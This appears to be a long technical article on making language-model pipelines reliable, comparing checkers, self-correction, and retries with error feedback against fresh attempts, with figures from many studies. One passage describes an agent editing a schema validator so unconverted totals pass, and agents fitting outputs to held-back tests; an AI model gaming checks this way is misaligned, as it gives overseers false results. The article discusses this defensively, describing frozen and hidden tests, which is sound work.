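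Their method, Weaver, needs correct answers for only about 1% of the questions. It estimates each checker's accuracy mainly from how often the checkers agree, assuming their mistakes are independent. With Weaver choosing among its answers, Llama averaged 87.7% across several reasoning and maths tasks, about as good as the much stronger model o3-mini. Running dozens of checkers takes a lot of compute, but the researchers trained a small model to imitate the combined checkers and kept almost all of their accuracy. This is good evidence that combining several weak checkers can produce a strong one. However, picking the best of many answers is easier than deciding whether to accept a single one, because the best answer can still get the highest score even if the scores are badly calibrated.

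### Withholding doubtful records

A checker can't correct errors by itself. Suppose the model converts 1,000 records and gets 950 right. A checker that misses 20% of errors and rejects 10% of correct outputs would accept 855 correct records and 10 wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 95% to 98.8% among the accepted records, but there are 95 fewer correct ones. To gain correct records, the workflow has to retry the rejected ones successfully.

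InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* benchmarks six layers that engineers add to make model outputs more reliable. Voting and self-correction did not recover accuracy and only withheld doubtful records. Deterministic checks did better than paid models, and the quality of the initial extraction limited how many good records the pipeline could produce. InfoQ therefore recommends measuring yield as well as accuracy, replacing generation with deterministic lookups where possible, and fixing the extraction before adding more checks.

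Retries recover nearly every rejected step in the earlier calculations, but they recover little if most errors come from a few records that the model can't read. A team can tell which case applies by measuring how many rejected records are correct after a retry.

### Can the model correct itself?

A harness can prompt a model to review and revise its own output without outside feedback, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that this often failed to improve answers to reasoning problems and sometimes made them worse. A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues distinguished several kinds of experiment that had all been called self-correction. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) explains that the distinction matters because improvement after outside feedback doesn't show that a model can find its own mistakes. Some early methods, such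 as Self-Refine, did improve answers by having the model critique them, so the evidence was mixed even then.

Part of the difficulty is simple arithmetic. Suppose a model gets 95% of steps right on the first attempt. When it revises its work, it fixes 30% of its errors and spoils 2% of its correct answers:

```
still right after revision     0.95 x 0.98 = 0.931
fixed by revision              0.05 x 0.30 = 0.015
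total                          0.946
```

Accuracy falls slightly, from 95% to 94.6%, even though the model is 15 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a correct one. A model that started at 50% would reach 64% with the same rates of fixing and spoiling answers. Self-correction therefore helps least when the model is already good, because it has more correct answers to spoil.

Letting the same model only accept or reject the output is safer than letting it revise the output. If the model catches 30% of its errors and wrongly rejects 2% of its correct answers, and each rejection leads to an independent fresh attempt, accuracy rises to 96.4%. Over 20 steps, the success rate is 48%, compared with 36% for no review and 33% for revision. A false rejection does little harm because the next attempt will probably be right too.

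*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Li that separately measured how well models detect, locate and correct errors. Li found that weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger models did. The stronger models' errors were deeper and harder to correct, which supports the worry that a better model may need a better checker for the errors it still makes.

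Models also treat their own errors differently from other people's. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) describes Tsui's 2025 work on this "self-correction blind spot". Adding the word "Wait" to the prompt made models start correcting themselves, so they already had at least part of the ability. Tsui traced the problem to too few examples of correction in the data used to train models to follow instructions. The blind spot suggests that a harness may get better checks by presenting the output in a separate call as someone else's work.

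Training models to reason hasn't clearly solved the problem of self-correction. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) tested whether small models could find and fix errors in their reasoning when they already had the correct answer. A model that fails at this is unlikely to manage without the answer. Beyond some length, longer self-correction was associated with lower accuracy in both ordinary and reasoning models. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes two existing methods, SCoRe and S2R, that train models specifically to correct themselves, using rewards to teach them to improve their answers over several turns or to verify them. The study also tested reasoning models by asking them to revise answers they had already thought through, which doesn't show what the reasoning training itself contributed.

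The most encouraging result for staged workflows comes from Zhao and colleagues, who gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 maths problems in which later problems used earlier answers. When the model solved each chain in one call, it got every problem right in 64 of 70 chains. With a separate call for each problem and the full history in each prompt, it got 65 chains entirely right. With short prompts and an accept-or-reject check by the same model, it got all 70 right. The last two designs differ in prompt length as well as checking, so the check may not explain all of the improvement. Still, a frontier model that checked its own work got near-perfect results on problems it usually solves, and the failures of 2023 are a poor guide to what such a model can do.

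### When retrying selects the wrong outputs

Retries keep going until something passes, which favours whatever passes most easily. On an easy step that is usually a correct output. On a step that the model gets wrong 95% of the time, a checker that misses one error in five will accept a wrong output nearly four times as often as a correct one:

```
correct and accepted     0.05
wrong and accepted       0.95 x 0.2 = 0.19
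accepted-error rate      0.19 / 0.24 = 79%
```

More retries can therefore make a task's accepted outputs less accurate, even though the rate for each step stays fixed. Suppose one step in 20 is this hard, and the others are easy enough to keep the average error rate at 5%. Then 1.0% of accepted outputs are wrong with one attempt per step, 2.3% with three attempts, and 4.0% with unlimited attempts, because retries let through hard steps that would otherwise have been rejected. An output that passes only on the fourth attempt almost certainly comes from a hard step and has a 79% chance of being wrong, so it deserves a closer look than one that passed immediately.

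False rejections can make this worse. If the schema requires a surname and a customer has only one name, every output that passes is wrong.

An agent with access to the checker can pass even more easily by changing it. In the shop's conversion, an agent that repeatedly sees "expected integer, found text" could edit the schema to allow text, and the run would then finish with the totals unconverted.

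MaxKernel guards against this by creating a set of tests from the reference program and freezing them before the agents start writing a kernel. The agents can't alter the tests to make the kernel pass. Tests written afterwards could simply confirm whatever the kernel does. If a kernel fails the numerical tests, or still doesn't compile after the allowed number of fixes, the system goes back to planning and tries another approach.

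Even when the tests are frozen, an agent can find a kernel that passes them and fails on other cases, and more attempts make that more likely. To catch this, the harness can hold back some tests, run them only on outputs that have passed the others, and keep the results from the model. The shop could do this with a sample of orders that a person has converted by hand. If the harness returns those failures as error messages, the model can fit its outputs to the held-back tests too, and they no longer provide an independent check. A frozen test can also be wrong and reject correct outputs, so a person needs to be able to unfreeze and correct it.

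## Is a retry with the error message better than a fresh attempt?

In several controlled experiments with small and medium-sized models, fresh attempts did as well as retries with feedback or better, even though feedback gives the model more information. This was apparently because the models tended to repeat a failed output they could see. Retries with feedback have done better on some other tasks, and there is very little controlled evidence on the strongest models of 2026.

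### Counting the extra attempts

The 2023 papers that introduced Reflexion and Self-Refine reported that models did better when they criticised their own outputs and tried again. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, points out that both papers measured the gain against baselines that didn't iterate. Researchers have almost always tested self-repair of code (also called self-debugging) the same way, comparing a retry that includes the failed program and the test output with no retry at all. But a retry can succeed by chance even if the prompt adds no information.

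In Verma's results, a small coding model solved 56.6% of tasks on its first attempt and 68.8% after up to eight retries with test output. This gain of 12.2 percentage points does not show that the feedback helped, because the model solved 74.9% with up to eight fresh attempts instead.

Newer papers still compare retrying on error messages with not retrying, rather than with making the same number of fresh attempts. In *UniPar*, Bitan, Kadosh and colleagues (2025) tested whether compiler and runtime errors help models translate programs for parallel computers by comparing several rounds of repair with none. *ATLAS* (2026) describes a system that turns compiled programs back into a form that a compiler can process. Five rounds of feedback raised the share of outputs that ran correctly from 56.9% to 94.5%. Five additional fresh attempts could have raised it to as much as 99%, but the paper doesn't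 test this, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the feedback.

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) made the first careful comparison of repairs and fresh attempts at equal budgets, counting every program the model wrote, including repairs. On 300 problems from the programming benchmark APPS, GPT-4 did 1.05 times as well as with fresh attempts alone when it wrote 10 programs and repaired each failure once. When it wrote two programs and tried 10 repairs of each failure, it did 0.97 times as well. Repair worked better when the model had a variety of programs to repair, probably because one of them was more likely to be nearly right.

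### What the failed output does to the next attempt

Verma tested Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on MBPP+, a benchmark of 378 short Python tasks. Each model wrote one program per task at temperature 0. If it failed, the model had up to eight retries at temperature 0.8, under one of four conditions:

- **Fresh attempt:** the original prompt and nothing else.
- **Empty notice:** the failed program and a statement that it was incorrect.
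- **Test output:** the failed program, the input on which it failed, the expected result and the actual result.
- **Reflection:** the same material as in the test-output condition, with an instruction to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting the program.

The empty notice serves as a control. Comparing retries after an empty notice with fresh attempts shows the effect of seeing the failed program, and comparing them with retries after the test output shows what the information in the message adds.

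| Model | First attempt | Fresh attempts | Empty notice | Test output | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7B | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

The two smaller models scored 6 to 7 points lower when shown the failed program, and both drops were statistically significant. The 7B model scored about 2 points lower, which could be chance. Replacing the empty notice with real test output added 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points, none of them significant. The test output could still help by a few points, but in the smaller models any benefit was too small to make up for the harm from the failed program.

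Fresh attempts also used the fewest output tokens at every model size. The 1.5B model generated 63,000 tokens with fresh attempts, 129,000 with test output and 345,000 with reflection. Reflection had the highest score at 7B, but its lead of 0.8 points was not significant and it used 2.5 times as many tokens.

Verma's explanation is anchoring. When the models could see their failed program, 33–68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2–14% of fresh attempts. The longer prompt doesn't seem to be the cause, because adding two solved programs from other tasks to the first attempt's prompt didn't change accuracy significantly. Reflection reduced the copying somewhat and was the best or joint best of the three conditions that showed the failed program.

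The original experiment used compressed versions of the models, so Verma repeated it with the uncompressed 1.5B model. Retries with test output again did worse than fresh attempts, by 6.3 points compared with 6.1 in the original. With DeepSeek-Coder, a different model family, they did 11.4 points worse at 1.3B and 2.9 points worse at 6.7B, though the 6.7B difference was not significant. Test output again had no measurable advantage over the empty notice.

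Across both families, models with better first attempts lost less from seeing the failed program. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B solved only 20% of tasks the first time and lost 13.8 points. Verma suggests that larger models copy about as much as smaller ones, but that their failed programs are better starting points. If so, anchoring might lower a frontier model's score very little on tasks like these. That alone would make feedback about as good as a fresh attempt, but not better.

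The first two of eight retries produced about half of the total gain (46–53%), so Verma recommends stopping after roughly two. But this gives up the other half, so it only makes sense if the later retries cost more than the extra solved tasks are worth.

### What the error message adds

In Verma's experiment, the test output always came with the failed program. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, varied the failed attempt and the checker's output separately, using proofs checked by Lean. They tested Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose model, with its thinking mode off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which specialises in proofs. Both models attempted difficult problems from MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics.

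For each problem, the researchers kept one failed proof and its error message fixed, and the model wrote four new proofs under each condition. This table gives the number of problems the model solved at least once. Every prompt includes an instruction to produce a correct, complete proof, and all except the first also include a statement that an earlier attempt failed.

| What else the prompt contains | Qwen (167 problems) | DeepSeek-Prover (137 problems) |
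|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempt) | 45 | 34 |
| Notice of failure only | 33 | 35 |
| Failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| Failed proof and another problem's error message | 27 | 12 |
| Error message without the failed proof | 41 | 30 |
| Another problem's error message, without the failed proof | 47 | 32 |
| Failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

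Showing the model its own failed proof lowered its success rate a lot, but showing it a failed proof of another theorem didn't, so the problem wasn't simply having a bad proof in the prompt. Qwen copied its own failed proof exactly in 16.6% of new attempts, and DeepSeek-Prover did so in 60.8%. When the prompt contained another theorem's proof instead, they reproduced their own failed proofs in only 0.6% and 1.6% of attempts. This fits anchoring, though it doesn't prove that copying caused the lower success rate.

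With Qwen, adding the correct error message to the failed proof raised the number of solved problems from 18 to 40. A message of similar type and length from another problem raised it only to 27, so the content mattered. Without the failed proof, the correct message did no better than a wrong one. The message seems to have helped mainly by undoing the harm from the failed proof.

The error message did not measurably help DeepSeek-Prover, possibly because Lean's library has changed. In 18 of its failed proofs, the message reported an unknown name, and all of those names had been valid in an older version of the library. The model may have learned only the old names, and an error message that just reports an unknown name doesn't include the new one.

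No kind of feedback was measurably better than a fresh attempt for either model. Qwen solved 47 problems when shown another problem's error message and 45 with a fresh attempt, a difference that could easily be chance. The wording of the fresh prompt made a much larger difference, since Qwen solved only 15 problems without the instruction to produce a correct, complete proof. A team that compared that bare prompt with the full feedback prompt would see an improvement from 15 to 40 and might credit the error message, even though adding the one-sentence instruction to the bare prompt was enough to reach 45.

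Most of Qwen's recovery came from fixing proofs written in the syntax of Lean 3, an obsolete version that the checker rejects. The failed proof used this syntax in 50 of the 167 problems. Qwen solved 8 of those 50 with the failed proof alone, 25 with the error message added and 31 with fresh attempts. On the other 117, the figures were 10, 15 and 14. So 17 of the 22 additional problems that Qwen solved with the message were among the 50 with old syntax. Naming the required version in the original prompt could prevent some of these failures and would take less compute than a retry.

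#### Up to 64 attempts

Li and Li also ran longer sequences of retries, in which each retry's prompt included the recent failures. Each model had its own set of 11 problems, with ten runs per problem and up to 64 attempts per run. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals for the difference from fresh attempts, in percentage points.

| What the retry prompt shows | Qwen solved | Difference from fresh | DeepSeek-Prover solved | Difference from fresh |
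|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempts) | 62.8% | | 75.3% | |
| Failed proofs | 22.7% | −40.1 (−62.2 to −17.0) | 24.5% | −50.7 (−67.6 to −33.6) |
| Failed proofs and error messages | 44.5% | −18.3 (−41.8 to +5.3) | 24.5% | −50.7 (−66.4 to −34.5) |
| Error messages only | 63.6% | +0.8 (−13.2 to +16.4) | 67.3% | −8.0 (−26.2 to +6.5) |

DeepSeek-Prover did clearly worse with a history of failed proofs than with fresh attempts, whether or not the history included the error messages. For Qwen, adding the error messages to the failed proofs raised success by 21.8 points (10.9 to 32.7). Obsolete syntax can't explain this gain, because it accounted for less than 1% of the failures in these runs. Even so, Qwen probably did worse with full feedback than with fresh attempts, though with only 11 problems the interval is too wide to be sure.

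Comparing equal numbers of attempts favors repair because its prompts are much longer. Qwen's prompts with failed proofs and error messages averaged about 9,100 tokens, compared with 115 for a fresh attempt. With a budget of 200,000 input and output tokens per run, full feedback trailed fresh attempts by 25.9 points on Qwen (2.4 to 50.4) and by 73.5 on DeepSeek-Prover (53.5 to 89.8), though a second statistical test left some doubt about the Qwen result. When only output tokens counted, the two methods did equally well on Qwen at a budget of 20,000 tokens, while full feedback still trailed by 28.2 points on DeepSeek-Prover at 5,000. Repair did not beat fresh attempts on any of these measures.

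İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, found a similar pattern in code. The experiment used 290 cases in which a model with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters had already failed eight times. Given four more attempts, the models solved 26 cases with fresh prompts and 8 with prompts that added only the failed code. Adding facts from the test results to the failed code raised the 8 to 26, while adding generic text in the same format raised it only to 11. The facts therefore helped in the main sample, whereas Verma found no measurable effect. But generic text did better than the facts in a small additional sample, so the disagreement remains open.

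For models like these, the results mostly favour leaving the failed output out of the next prompt. A harness can still include the error message alone. Li and Li found no measurable benefit from that, but it did much less harm than showing the failed proofs.

### When feedback does better

An error message is more likely to help if it contains facts that the model can't easily work out. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) asked models to write short lists of rules for controlling an agent, such as a robot that must visit several places without hitting a moving obstacle. The robot sometimes slips sideways, so a rule that looks sensible can still be too risky. The checker calculates the probability that the rules meet each requirement. Its feedback lists situations in which runs are likely to fail, along with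 the rule that applied and the risk of each possible move. Without the checker, the model would have to do a long probability calculation to get this information.

With this feedback, rules written by Claude Haiku 5.5 passed on 91.3% of new random maps, compared with 77.0% when the model restarted from the original prompt each time. Both methods used about 56 model calls. On a second set of maps with more regular layouts, the pass rates were 89.4% with feedback and 75.0% with restarts, and the feedback method used slightly fewer calls. On a third task, both methods succeeded every time.

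This is good evidence that feedback can beat fresh attempts at an equal number of calls, but the feedback method also used fresh attempts. On the random maps, it started eight separate attempts and ran each for up to seven rounds. This fits the finding by Olausson and colleagues that repair benefits from a variety of first attempts. A harness that keeps repairing one unlucky first output might do much worse.

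#### When fresh attempts rarely succeed

Feedback could also help on tasks where the model usually makes the same mistake, since a fresh attempt will probably repeat it. In *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, Adnan and Kuhn (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, selecting tasks that the models had failed even after five repair attempts with ordinary error messages. In all of these tasks, the last program ran but gave a wrong result.

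A message about a wrong result often doesn't show where the program went wrong, so the researchers added a trace, a record of the values of the program's variables as it ran. Without a trace, a model has to simulate the program step by step, and its errors can compound.

On BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks, a new run with traces solved 299 of the 1,014 failed tasks across the four models, while six fresh attempts solved 227. These counts give success rates of 29.5% with traces and 22.4% with fresh attempts, though the abstract gives 26.7% for traces. The advantage was larger for the largest model, which solved 58 of its 214 failed tasks with traces and 34 with fresh attempts. The smallest model solved 93 of its 320 with traces and 84 with fresh attempts. The largest model had failed fewer tasks, so those tasks were probably harder and less likely to be solved by another fresh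 attempt.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, fresh attempts solved 29 of 449 failed tasks and retries with a trace solved 22, a difference that could be due to chance. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that programs for these problems more often fail because the model chose the wrong algorithm. A trace shows what the program did, but the model still has to think of another algorithm. They didn't classify the causes of failure, so this explanation is untested.

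Repair is therefore not necessarily the better choice when fresh attempts rarely succeed. In Li and Li's experiment, fresh attempts also rarely solved the 117 problems without obsolete syntax, and full feedback did no better. Olausson and colleagues, however, found larger gains from repair on harder problems. On competition problems, GPT-3.5 did up to 34% better with repair than with fresh attempts. That was the best result among several ways of dividing the budget, and GPT-3.5's gains across all the problems were marginal.

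#### Long outputs with a local fault

Repair makes the most sense when an output is long and nearly right. If a 500-line program has one wrong condition, a fresh attempt rewrites the other 499 lines too and may introduce new mistakes. Anchoring could even help here, because most of the program should stay the same.

Experiments with chip kernels show that feedback often leads to local edits. In *KernelBenchX* (2026), 102 of one system's 352 successive revisions didn't change the code substantially, and another 101 mainly fixed masks, the conditions that control which data each part of a kernel may read or write. Across the revisions, the share of correct kernels rose from 18.2% to 30.7%. In the first round, newly repaired kernels had an average speedup of 1.16, compared with 1.58 for those already correct, so a repair can pass the tests and still be a mediocre solution. In *KernelBench* (2025),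 DeepSeek-R1 also produced more kernels that were both correct and fast with more rounds of feedback.

Improvement over successive rounds could come from the feedback, the extra attempts, or both. These results don't establish that repair works best on long outputs with small faults, though that is a reasonable expectation.

#### Stronger models and models trained for repair

Stronger models may be better at interpreting error messages. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), repair matched or beat fresh attempts for three of four models from 2024 and 2025 on the programming benchmark HumanEval. Repair also used 11–54% fewer tokens. However, the repair attempts ran at temperature 0 and the fresh attempts at 0.8, so feedback wasn't the only difference.

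Olausson and colleagues found that repair depended heavily on the quality of the diagnosis. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 33.3% of the time when it explained its own failures and 52.6% of the time when human programmers explained them. Weaker models' repairs also succeeded more often when stronger models explained the failures. This suggests that feedback will become more useful as models get better at diagnosing failures, although better models will also succeed more often on fresh attempts.

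*Contextual Drag* found that failed attempts can harm even frontier models' performance. However, Li and Li cite Requena and colleagues (2026), who found that frontier models proved theorems more efficiently by refining their proofs than by repeatedly starting again. But the system they used could also search Lean's library and managed what stayed in its prompt, so the error message may not explain the difference.

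No published experiment seems to have compared retries with error messages to fresh attempts on the strongest models of late 2026, with an equal budget and nothing else changed. The closest results, from Arya and colleagues, are for Claude Haiku 5.5, which is a small model. The losses in Verma's 1.5B model may not carry over to a frontier model, but a stronger model won't necessarily benefit from feedback either. A team can run the comparison on its own stages by sending half of the rejected outputs back with feedback and giving the other half fresh attempts.

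Training could also change the answer. Verma, İşcan, and Li and Li all used models as released, without training them to repair their output. İşcan cites a 33-billion-parameter model that scored highly on coding benchmarks after training on several rounds of execution feedback, and Li and Li cite provers trained to repair proofs. Such training might teach a model to change the faulty part instead of copying the whole output. An experiment would still have to compare repair with fresh attempts by the same trained model, on an equal budget, to show that repair is the better use of that budget.

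### How stage size changes the choice

None of these experiments varied the number of steps in a stage, so the link between stage size and the kind of retry is an inference. A short stage takes little work to redo, and a fresh attempt will probably succeed if the model usually gets each step right. A longer stage takes more work to redo, and a fresh attempt has to get every step right again, while a repair can keep more of the work that was already correct.

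The shop's conversion gives an idea of where the balance might change. Suppose again that a fresh attempt gets each step right 95% of the time, independently. Suppose also that a retry with feedback fixes each wrong step with probability 60% and leaves every correct step alone. This table gives the chance that one retry succeeds after a stage has failed:

| Steps in the stage | Fresh attempt | Retry with feedback |
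|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 60% |
| 5 | 77% | 58% |
| 10 | 60% | 54% |
| 20 | 36% | 48% |
| 40 | 13% | 36% |

Under these assumptions, retrying with feedback becomes better than a fresh attempt at about 13 steps. If anchoring were stronger and a retry fixed only 30% of wrong steps, the threshold would be about 40 steps. The 60% and 30% are invented for illustration, and a team would have to measure its own rate. The calculation also assumes that the message helps with every wrong step and that the repair doesn't break anything else, which is optimistic for long outputs.

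Repair can also cost less than a fresh attempt. A fresh attempt at a 20-step stage has to produce all 20 steps again. A repair can be much shorter if the harness lets the model return only its changes, though the model still has to read the failed output. If the model has to write out the whole stage either way, repair saves no output tokens per attempt and needs a longer prompt.

Short stages have an exception too. If the model keeps failing the same step, its chance of succeeding on the next fresh attempt is probably well below 95%. In the shop's conversion, a model may copy "1.250,00" every time because it doesn't know totals must be whole numbers of cents. The schema validator's message contains the missing rule, and the harness can give the model that rule without showing it the failed record.

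## What should an error message say, and when should retrying stop?

An error message helps most when it includes information the model can't easily work out, such as which values the checker accepts. Even with good messages, most of the gain usually comes from the first few retries, so a harness also needs rules for when to start over, change something else or give up.

### Listing what the checker would accept

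*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) compared four kinds of message on 50 small text-adventure games generated by TextWorld. Each game had three rooms, four objects and a goal that took two steps. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and the game ran it from the start. If a command was impossible at that point, the checker rejected the plan. The model had four calls per game, including the first attempt, and every retry prompt also showed the rejected plan.

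| What the message contained | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B won | Llama-3.1-8B won |
|---|---|---|
| The raw error, such as "Command 1 is not admissible" | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Location and rejected command, as JSON fields | 18 | 9 |
| Location, rejected command and up to 12 possible commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same information as JSON fields | 36 | 29 |

The full JSON message raised success by 44 percentage points for Qwen and 42 for Llama compared with the raw error. Most of the gain came from the list of possible commands, which added 36 and 40 points to a message that already gave the location and the rejected command. Prose worked about as well as JSON, although the models needed slightly fewer calls with JSON.

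On a subset of 15 games, raising the limit from four calls to eight added no wins with the raw error. With the list, it raised Llama's wins from 9 to 11 and Qwen's from 11 to 12.

The experiment didn't compare these retries with fresh attempts, so it doesn't show that the full message works better than leaving the failure out. The main runs used temperature 0, at which a fresh attempt would mostly repeat the first plan. At temperature 0.3, Qwen won 5 or 6 of 20 games with the raw error and 13 to 16 with the list.

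### How much does the list give away?

In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command failed. The message listed 12 possible commands, including "take spork from type 4 chest", which was the exact wording the game required. The model used that command in its next plan and won.

The model still had to choose, because the list was in no useful order. Picking at random from 12 commands would find a particular one within three retries only about a quarter of the time. With the list in prose, Qwen won 26 of the 41 games in which its first plan had failed. The list nearly eliminated impossible commands, but 13 of the 15 games Qwen never won ended with a plan of possible commands that didn't reach the goal.

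This worked partly because the game also tested the choice, which a schema validator doesn't do. Suppose the shop's new system allows three payment statuses (paid, refunded and cancelled) and the model writes "settled". If the error message lists the three, the model can fix the format, but the validator will accept any of them, including the two that are wrong. Unless something else checks the content, listing the allowed values can replace a visible error with a wrong value that passes.

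No error message can help with an error that the checker misses. Ray and Goyal also gave Qwen 15 programming problems and checked each answer with one visible test. All 15 answers passed, so the model received no feedback, but one of them failed the hidden tests.

### One rejection in three versions

Here are three messages that the shop's harness could send after the model fails to convert the total of order 1047:

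```
bare refusal       REJECT

location and       REJECT: order 1047, field total_cents:
value              expected integer, found text "1.250,00"

full repair hint   REJECT: order 1047, field total_cents:
                   expected integer, found text "1.250,00".
                   The point separates thousands and the comma
                   comes before the cents. Remove both.
```

From a bare refusal, the model learns only that something in the stage is wrong, so it may change records that were right. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) illustrates the risk. Researchers told a chemistry model that its answers were wrong, whether or not they were. The model abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones.

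If the error message gives the location and value, the model can leave the other records alone. But it could still write a wrong integer, such as 125, which only the tests would catch.

The full hint almost does the step for the model. Engineers who know the rule this well could put it in the original prompt and avoid a retry. A hint can also be wrong for some records. If another order has the total "1.250" with no cents, removing the point gives 1250 cents, which is 12.50 euros instead of 1,250.

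The type of error affects how much a message can help. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, models repaired about 77% of errors where a program used an undefined name, but only about 45% of those where it ran and gave a wrong result. The message for an undefined name identifies what is missing. Asking the model to work out the cause before fixing the program also helped. For Llama 3.3 70B, two repairs gained 12.2 points with this step and 6.7 without it, though some of the difference may be variation between runs.

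### Does the message have to match the failure?

A detailed message might help because it explains the specific failure, or because it contains advice that would have been useful anyway. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) separated these two effects. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote programs that told a simulated robot arm to lift or stack cubes. The researchers collected 252 failed programs and allowed up to five retries for each, resetting the scene every time.

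After each failure, a simple program assigned the failure one of 14 labels, such as "object grasped but not lifted", and looked up fixed instructions for that label. The model then wrote a new program without seeing the failed one, except in the last row of this table.

| What the retry prompt added | Recovered within five retries |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempt) | 68.3% |
| Instructions for this failure | 85.3% |
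| Instructions for a different kind of failure at the same task | 86.1% |
| One fixed set of instructions for the task | 86.1% |
| A repeat of rules already in the prompt | 61.1% |
| Instructions for this failure, and the failed program to edit | 21.4% |

Attempts with the instructions clearly did better than fresh attempts, but matching the instructions to the failure made no measurable difference. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of matching runs from −6.3 to +4.8 points, so a small benefit is possible. In a wider comparison on 354 failures, matched feedback did 2.3 points better than feedback copied from other episodes, though this difference could also be due to chance.

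Advice that doesn't depend on the failure can go in the first prompt. On 700 new scenes, giving the fixed instructions from the start raised success on the first attempt from 19.3% to 36.9%. Within six attempts, the model succeeded on 92.4% of scenes with these instructions, 89.6% when it got matched instructions after each failure, and 73.1% with fresh attempts alone. The difference between 92.4% and 89.6% was not significant, but the fixed instructions used 19% fewer tokens per solved scene. The prompt with the fixed instructions also changed the general request to write a program, which may explain some of the improvement.

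*Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with OpenCodeInterpreter, a coding tool. The first repair raised the number of completed tasks by only 4.6% when the first prompt included the tests, but almost tenfold when it left them out. Later repairs added little in either version. A large gain from repair may therefore just mean that the first prompt left something out.

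Advice can also make retries less successful. One of Aphale and Singh's templates told the robot to grasp objects at the centre, but one task required it to grasp a nut by the rim. On that task, recovery was 82.5% with the instructions, compared with 97.5% with fresh attempts. In an earlier comparison, when the prompt included the templates for all kinds of failure, recovery was 36 percentage points lower than with fresh attempts.

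The game experiment probably came out differently because the possible commands depend on where the player is, so a list from another game would rarely help. The robot labels were so coarse that advice for one failure often suited another. In the shop, the rule for converting totals belongs in the original prompt because it applies to every order, while the fact that order 1047 refers to a missing customer belongs in the error message.

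### When good feedback doesn't fix the error

*FEEDBACK FRICTION* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models could gain from nearly ideal feedback. The models were three large Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks covered competition maths, science, general knowledge and multiplication of five-digit numbers. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback with access to the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. A filter removed the answer from the feedback. The model then tried again, up to ten times, with its earlier answers and all the feedback in the prompt.

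Detailed feedback helped a lot. With it, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on the maths competition AIME 2024, 26.7 points more than when the model was told only that its answer was wrong. But every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the feedback correctly. Even the best models stayed 15–25% below that level on AIME and 3–8% below on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

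The researchers had another model, o4-mini, classify the problems that the two versions of Claude never solved. It attributed 63–100% of them, depending on the task, to "feedback resistance", meaning that Claude didn't manage to use clear and accurate feedback. Most of the rest involved poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the classifications they checked.

"Resistance" may be a misleading name, because a model can interpret advice correctly and still be unable to carry it out. On a multiplication task with unfamiliar rules, no model got above 20%. Anchoring could also explain part of the result, since the prompts contained every earlier wrong answer. Raising the temperature each round barely helped. Generating 25 answers and discarding any the model had already given helped more, but still left a gap. The researchers found no link between resistance and the model's confidence,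 the familiarity of the subject or the number of reasoning steps.

Later tests give a mixed picture:

- *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that feedback helped a large model fix 95.6% of deliberately corrupted responses, compared with 86.3% without it. A small model went from 42.7% to 77.9%.
- *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) tested whether agents would stop using tools that had become unreliable. A message that a tool was temporarily unavailable helped GPT-5.5 no more than a bare failure signal. Its score on adapting to the change was 0.05 with the message and 0.06 without. The message didn't name a tool that worked.
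- In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking solved up to 68% of planning puzzles with the most detailed feedback. With a different style of prompt, its success fell steadily as the feedback became more detailed.
- *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found that feedback written by a language model made MiniMax-M2.1 substantially worse and gave Qwen3-8B no net gain.

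Feedback on a flawed response is often useful, and the older result may not hold for newer models. But more detail in an error message doesn't reliably help, so a team needs to test its messages on its own stages.

### How quickly retries stop helping

Kiecker and colleagues tested six combinations of coding tools and tasks with three models, allowing up to ten repairs. The first three or four repairs produced most of the gain, and further gains were close to zero soon after the fifth to seventh. This table shows how many tasks had succeeded after each attempt in three other studies. The Python figures come from *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, the image figures from *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026), and the package figures from *EvidenT* (2026), which describes a system for repairing software packages that fail to build.

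| Task and model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 87% | 92% | 93% | 94% |
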